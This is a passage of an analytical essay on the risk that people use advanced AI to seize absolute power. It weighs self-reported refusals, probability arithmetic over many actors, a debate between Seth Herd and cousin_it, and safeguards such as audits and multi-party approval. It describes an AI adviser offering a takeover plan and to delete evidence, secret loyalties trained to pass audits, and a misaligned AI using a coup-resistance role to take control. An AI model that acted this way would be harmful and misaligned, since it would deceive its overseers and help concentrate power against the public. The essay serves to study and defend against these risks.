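Davidson answered that the reason people don't think about seizing power may be that they have no chance of succeeding. Anyone who did think about it might let something slip and ruin their career for nothing. If AI made success plausible, thinking about it would become more useful, and more people might do it. If he is right, a person's honest report today that absolute power has never tempted them would tell us little about what they would do once they could get it.

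He also doesn't expect most power grabs to begin with a decision to seize power. A leader wants more influence to get more done, and keeps looking for ways to double it. Along the way, he might fail to report an impressive new capability because the rules were ambiguous, or give himself the final say over the AI's behaviour and call it a safety measure. By the time he has enough power to take over, he may be convinced that the government is doing terrible damage. Then his AI adviser tells him it has a nearly foolproof plan and can delete the evidence if the plan fails.

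This is speculation, but it fits the self-prediction experiments fairly well. People predicted their own conduct badly when they had only a short description of a situation, and "Would you seize power?" describes only the last step of this story. It might be more useful to ask executives whether they would let someone else approve changes to how their AI behaves, since they can answer that today and others can see whether they do it.

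### What a stated refusal is worth

The earlier invented example assumed that half of all people would take absolute power, and that 80 percent of these takers and 95 percent of true refusers would say they would refuse it. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the people who control advanced AI would take it, with the other rates unchanged. Out of 1,000 such people, 240 of the 300 takers and 665 of the 700 refusers would say they would refuse. The chance that someone who says so is a taker is therefore about 27 percent, only three or four percentage points below the original 30 percent.

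The people who did not say they would refuse would be the remaining 60 takers and 35 non-takers, so each would have a 63 percent chance of being a taker. But anyone who understood this would make sure to say they would refuse.

Repeating the promise doesn't help much either. If ten refusals by the same person were independent evidence, they would lower the 30 percent to about 7. But someone who would take power and says no the first time, whether out of tact or an honest mistake about themselves, would probably say no the other nine times for the same reason.

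Something that takers are reluctant to do would be better evidence. Suppose 60 percent of the true refusers would give an independent body the power to remove them, but only 20 percent of the takers would. Someone who had done this would then have a 12.5 percent chance of being a taker. These numbers are again invented, and the gap between the two groups would shrink if leaders found ways to grant this power without giving up control, for instance by choosing the body's members.

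### When many people get the chance

Even if each person is unlikely to seize power, the risk adds up when many people get the chance. If a person has probability *p* of carrying out a power grab and *n* people get independent chances, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 people each independently have a 5 percent chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. At 1 percent each, it is about 18 percent. To keep the total below 5 percent, each person's chance would have to be under about 0.26 percent, or one in 390. No interview or personality test could come close to showing that someone's chance is that low.

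Twenty is a plausible number. Several companies and governments might control sufficiently powerful AI, their leaders will change over the years, and a few senior engineers might be able to tamper with it. When one of these people declines to seize power, the opportunity usually passes to a successor or a rival, so the risk falls permanently only if somebody removes the opportunity.

The formula also helps make sense of Davidson's 40 percent. If 20 executives had equal and independent chances of doing something outrageous, each would need only about a 2.5 percent chance for there to be a 40 percent chance that at least one of them did. So someone could agree with Davidson and still expect almost every executive to behave well.

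But the chances wouldn't be independent, because the same facts about technology and law would affect everyone. This can make the risk lower or higher. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that safeguards make a power grab impossible, and that otherwise each of the 20 people has a 10 percent chance of carrying one out. Each person's chance is still 5 percent overall, but the chance that at least one of them does it falls from 64 percent to about 44 percent. A failed attempt could also frighten everyone into adopting safeguards, which would lower the next person's chance.

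80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes everyone else is trying to gain control, some may try to take it first. This is how Hanson's dozen people ended up fighting over a ring that none of them wanted anyone to have. In that situation, 5 percent would be the wrong starting figure, because each person's chance of trying to take control depends on how frightened they are. Public warnings about power grabs could add to this fear, so 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now without working on it directly.

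### The sort of person who would go through with it

People who seize power are unlikely to be typical of those who could have. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that they are likely to be less moral than average and to have more "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). Because people vary greatly in how kind they are, those who seize power might rule badly even if the average person would rule tolerably.

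This selection effect is probably stronger when power is harder to seize. As an invented example, say one person in 20 is callous. If a power grab took years of plotting, half of the callous people and 5 percent of the others might go through with it, and callous people would make up 34 percent of usurpers. If it only meant saying yes to an AI adviser, 90 percent of the callous people and half of the others might do it. Callous people would then make up 9 percent of usurpers, but about seven times as many people would seize power. Making power grabs easier could therefore produce more rulers who resemble ordinary people, which is reassuring only if ordinary people would use absolute power well.

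Davidson gives one reason to hope that a usurper would behave better after taking power. People with these traits often hurt others to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world amid great abundance would have less to gain from doing so. But he thinks some would still do terrible things out of sadism or a desire for revenge.

He even leans towards thinking that a human takeover of the world would be worse than an AI takeover. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and he thinks current models seem kinder and more patient than most people. He also expects a superintelligent AI to avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, although a human who followed its advice could avoid them too.

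The comparison is closer than this suggests. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one important way, and we know much less about what an AI might want than about what people want. Davidson thinks developers might fail to make an AI accept human control but still succeed in giving it decent values. He also admits that future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than kindness. His argument, which he describes as a rough research note, relies heavily on the good behavior of today's AI continuing in systems powerful enough to seize a country. Still, his point about human usurpers doesn't depend on whether AI would be better or worse.

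### Whether secure power would improve people

Seth Herd is much more optimistic about human rulers. In 2026 he debated cousin_it, another writer on AI, about what would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them around ten times to try to answer each other's latest version.

Herd and his opponent would both prefer that nobody build such an AI. If somebody does, Herd thinks it would be less dangerous for one person to control it than for everyone to have one, because somebody would eventually use theirs to create a weapon that no defence could stop. His opponent expects defences to improve along with weapons, and is more afraid of one person having sole control.

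Herd argues that power has made rulers worse because it has never been secure. Kings and dictators lived among rivals who might kill them and their families, and among advisers who lied to them. He says many of the worst disasters under dictators came from greed or bad information, and he suspects that famines caused by mismanagement killed far more people than deliberate cruelty did. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could get the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Since most people wish others at least a little more good than harm, Herd expects such a ruler to treat people well and gradually become a better person.

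He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that a truly horrible person gains control at 1 to 10 percent. These figures are for the long run, after decades or centuries of reflection. He accepts that the first years could be rough, and says he is very uncertain.

Herd is probably right that security would remove some motives for cruelty, a point Yudkowsky had made to Hanson. But people also mistreat others when they have nothing to fear. The Swiss students who led groups were in no danger from their followers, and most of those who gained more power took money from their followers. A ruler who owned everything wouldn't need the money, but people sometimes harm others even when they gain no money by it. The students in Arizona paid to make a stranger poorer, although the sums were tiny and it was only a game.

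The claim that secure power would also improve a ruler's character has much less support. Nobody has observed such a ruler, so Herd has to argue from what comfort and safety do for ordinary people. One reader of the debate objected that people often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and that a ruler with endless pleasant distractions might never do so. Herd thinks boredom or curiosity would eventually lead the ruler to examine his life. That might take a very long time, and the ruler could make permanent decisions in the meantime.

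cousin_it counters with the example of Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo treated people there horribly. The same man ruled both, so his character can't explain the difference, and cousin_it concludes that the difference in power does. This is a good comparison, but Leopold was also making money from Congolese rubber, which is how Herd explains the cruelty. The case shows that a ruler who is decent to some of his subjects may be monstrous to others, but we can't tell from it whether Leopold would have been monstrous without the rubber.

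A ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's labour, but cousin_it doesn't find that comforting, because the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. Herd answers that land was scarce then, whereas a ruler with whole galaxies could easily leave people alone. But even a very rich ruler might prefer to spend his resources on new creatures that he liked better than us. And cousin_it also points out that rich societies could already prevent a good deal of homelessness cheaply and don't. This is a problem for Herd's argument, which relies on people being generous when they have to give up little.

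They also disagree about whether a ruler would listen to good advice. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and cousin_it expects them to demand AI that flatters them too. He cites the US government's insistence that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on the government. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked, and that the owner would find it hard to forget having asked. Herd concedes elsewhere that rulers might well ask. Even without asking for flattery, a ruler could avoid the truth by never raising the subject, much as the students who cheated on a coin toss avoided judging themselves.

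On this point cousin_it has the better argument, which matters a lot because Herd's optimism depends on the ruler hearing criticism and taking it seriously.

### When the AI recommends taking over

Herd accepts that good people might decline to take over even when they could do it without bloodshed. But he expects them to set aside their scruples once a trustworthy AI tells them that holding back would probably lead to disaster. People who now say they would refuse power are imagining the decision without this advice. If Herd is right, many who sincerely say they would refuse would take power after hearing it.

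A superintelligence might advise its owner against taking power, because people often overrate themselves as rulers, or it might suggest a way to stop anyone from gaining absolute power. Its advice would depend on how its developers had trained it and how its owner put the question. An owner who asked "How can I make sure the right side wins?" might get a plan without ever having asked whether he should carry it out.

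Herd's optimism could make people more willing to take over. Someone who believes that secure power would make them a better person could easily value the world at 90 under their own rule, compared with 100 with no absolute ruler and 20 under a rival. By the earlier inequality, they should take power once the rival has more than a 12.5 percent chance of taking it.

But if the theory is applied fairly, the rival's rule should look better too. If it would also be worth 90, there is no reason to beat the rival to power, because even certain rule by the rival would be no worse than one's own. The argument for taking power then depends on how bad the world would be with no absolute ruler. Herd thinks such a world could be very bad if many people had AI that could invent new weapons, so he can't use his own theory to rule out taking power. But a frightened leader is more likely to apply the theory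 to himself than to his competitors.

### Safeguards that don't rely on promises

Davidson's best reason for thinking a power grab probably won't happen is based on people's incentives and has little to do with their character. He told 80,000 Hours that nearly everyone who now has some power, including most employees of AI companies, would lose out, so they have good reason to agree on safeguards while they still can.

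One option is to require several people to approve any important use of the most powerful AI, or any change to whom it obeys. Suppose again that 20 people each have an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to seize power. If any of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one was willing would be 64 percent. If it took two people, the chance that enough were willing would be 26 percent, and if it took three, about 8 percent. Herd also thinks a small group would be safer than a single ruler, because one terrible person would be less likely to get full control.

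The 8 percent estimate would be far too low if the group seized power together. Its members might choose one another, share the same fears, or persuade a reluctant colleague. Much also depends on who gets a veto. 80,000 Hours points out that giving the government more oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Davidson told AXRP that a single national AI project could be safer than the current arrangements if its designers took great care to prevent coups. He thinks several projects under strict regulation would probably be safer still.

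Outside audits could check whether an AI secretly favours someone, whether staff could tamper with it unnoticed, and whether a company is hiding what its best models can do. Audits are better than promises in that a plotter has to deceive people who are looking for evidence. They also help prevent accidents and other misconduct, so a company can accept them without admitting that anyone suspects its leaders of planning a coup.

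But an audit can only find what the auditors know how to detect. If the people who plant a secret loyalty can see the tests, they can train the AI to pass them. Davidson therefore wants companies to separate the teams that train AI from the teams that test it. Even then, a company with much better AI than anyone else might hide a loyalty that no outsider could find. Auditors also need someone willing to act on their findings. If a president ordered the military to use AI that obeyed only him, the loyalty might not even be secret, but an audit wouldn't help if nobody had the power to stop him.

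Developers can also train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. This might work better than relying on people to refuse, because soldiers may fear punishment or want to be on the winning side, and an AI need not have either motive.

A power grab consists of many tasks that look harmless on their own. Davidson made this point to AXRP about surveillance states, which a government could build out of narrow jobs such as matching photographs or sorting records. An AI that would refuse to help with a coup might still do every one of these tasks. Refusal by most systems also won't stop the few that obey, as in Davidson's example of an automated army in which 90 percent does nothing.

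Developers could go further and train AI to resist a coup actively. The AI would then have to decide which side was legitimate, perhaps within minutes and with both sides claiming to defend the constitution. If it chose wrongly, it could overthrow a lawful government, and a misaligned AI could use this role as an excuse to take control. A more cautious approach would be to train AI to refuse orders to help with a coup and to alert courts, legislators and other officials, as long as they still had some way to stop whoever gave the orders.
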